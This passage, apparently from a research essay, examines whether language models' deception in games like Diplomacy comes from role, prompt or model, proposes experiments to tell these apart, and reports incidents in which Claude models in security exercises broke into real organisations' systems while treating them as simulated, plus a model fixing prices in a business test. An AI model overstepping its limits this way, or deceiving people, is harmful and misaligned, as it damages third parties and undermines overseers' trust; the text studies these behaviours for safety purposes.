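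Conduct that goes against the instructions reveals more about what the model adds. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, Kimi K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, though it could have defended the city. Russia soon attacked again. When o3, writing as Tsar Nicholas, offered the Sultan an honourable exit, Kimi agreed to disband its fleet and passed on information about Italy's plans. None of this could help Turkey reach 18 centres. A defeated ruler in a historical drama might well behave this way, which fits the role-play account, but an assistant's habit of being agreeable would also explain it. Duffy and colleagues connect the surrender with o3's strength, because Kimi had bullied the weaker Devstral-Small when playing France. However, Kimi's country and board position also differed.

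They also suggest that o3's friendly relations made it reluctant to take its allies' territory, which would be a preference the prompt had not supplied. As evidence, they report that o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 in games with them. Their published p-values imply that this drop of about 2.5 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

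### Changing the part, the prompt or the player

After the moderator announces the result, an experimenter could ask the model that played the Demon for an accurate account of who lied to whom. If the model still covers for its teammates, the aim has outlasted the game. The aim may still belong to the character, since the conversation is full of the Demon's lines and the model may simply be continuing them. A stricter test is a new conversation with no mention or record of the game. If the model favoured its old side there too, the aim could not have come from the character or the prompt.

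An experimenter could separate the effect of the character from that of the winning condition by varying them independently. The prompt would call the player either "the Demon" or "Player 3", and that player would win either if the villagers died or if they survived. A model that imitates demons from fiction will scheme against the villagers whenever it is called the Demon, while a model that pursues the stated outcome will do so whenever it needs them dead to win, whatever its name. If one model lies less than others in all four versions, its restraint probably comes from the model itself rather than from the character or the winning condition.

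Harnesses that keep a diary allow another test, based on Keeling and Street's example of the language model that replaces Roberta. Halfway through a game of Diplomacy, the experimenter could replace Kimi K2 with Gemini but keep France's diary, goals and alliances. If France continued with the same plans, those plans would belong to the character the record describes. If France also began to keep its promises as often as Gemini usually does, that trait would belong to the model.

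It is harder to find out whether conduct in games predicts conduct elsewhere. Skill seems to carry over to some extent, since the Diplomacy scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Honesty may be different, because the rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and a person who lies freely in the game may be honest at work. A study would have to rank the same models by how often they break promises in games and in ordinary tasks, then compare the two rankings. The four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues counted would be too few, because two random rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24.

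### When the simulation was real

Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a role-played action can have real consequences. Someone who has sent money to a fraudster gains little comfort from learning that the chatbot was playing a part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four related cases. In security exercises, Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

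Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Researchers replayed the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, with edited evidence. When they made the signs that the systems were real clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

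Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The aim therefore came from the prompt, while the models were willing to pursue it recklessly and were biased towards reading the evidence as simulated. These tendencies varied between models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

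A model's statements outside an exercise can also be a poor predictor of its behavior inside one. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business test, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

A model that lies in Diplomacy might still be honest with people it could harm, but only if it can tell the two situations apart. So to predict its behavior, researchers also need to test how it decides that something is a game. They could start a negotiation as an exercise and gradually add signs that the other side is a real company with real money at stake. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.
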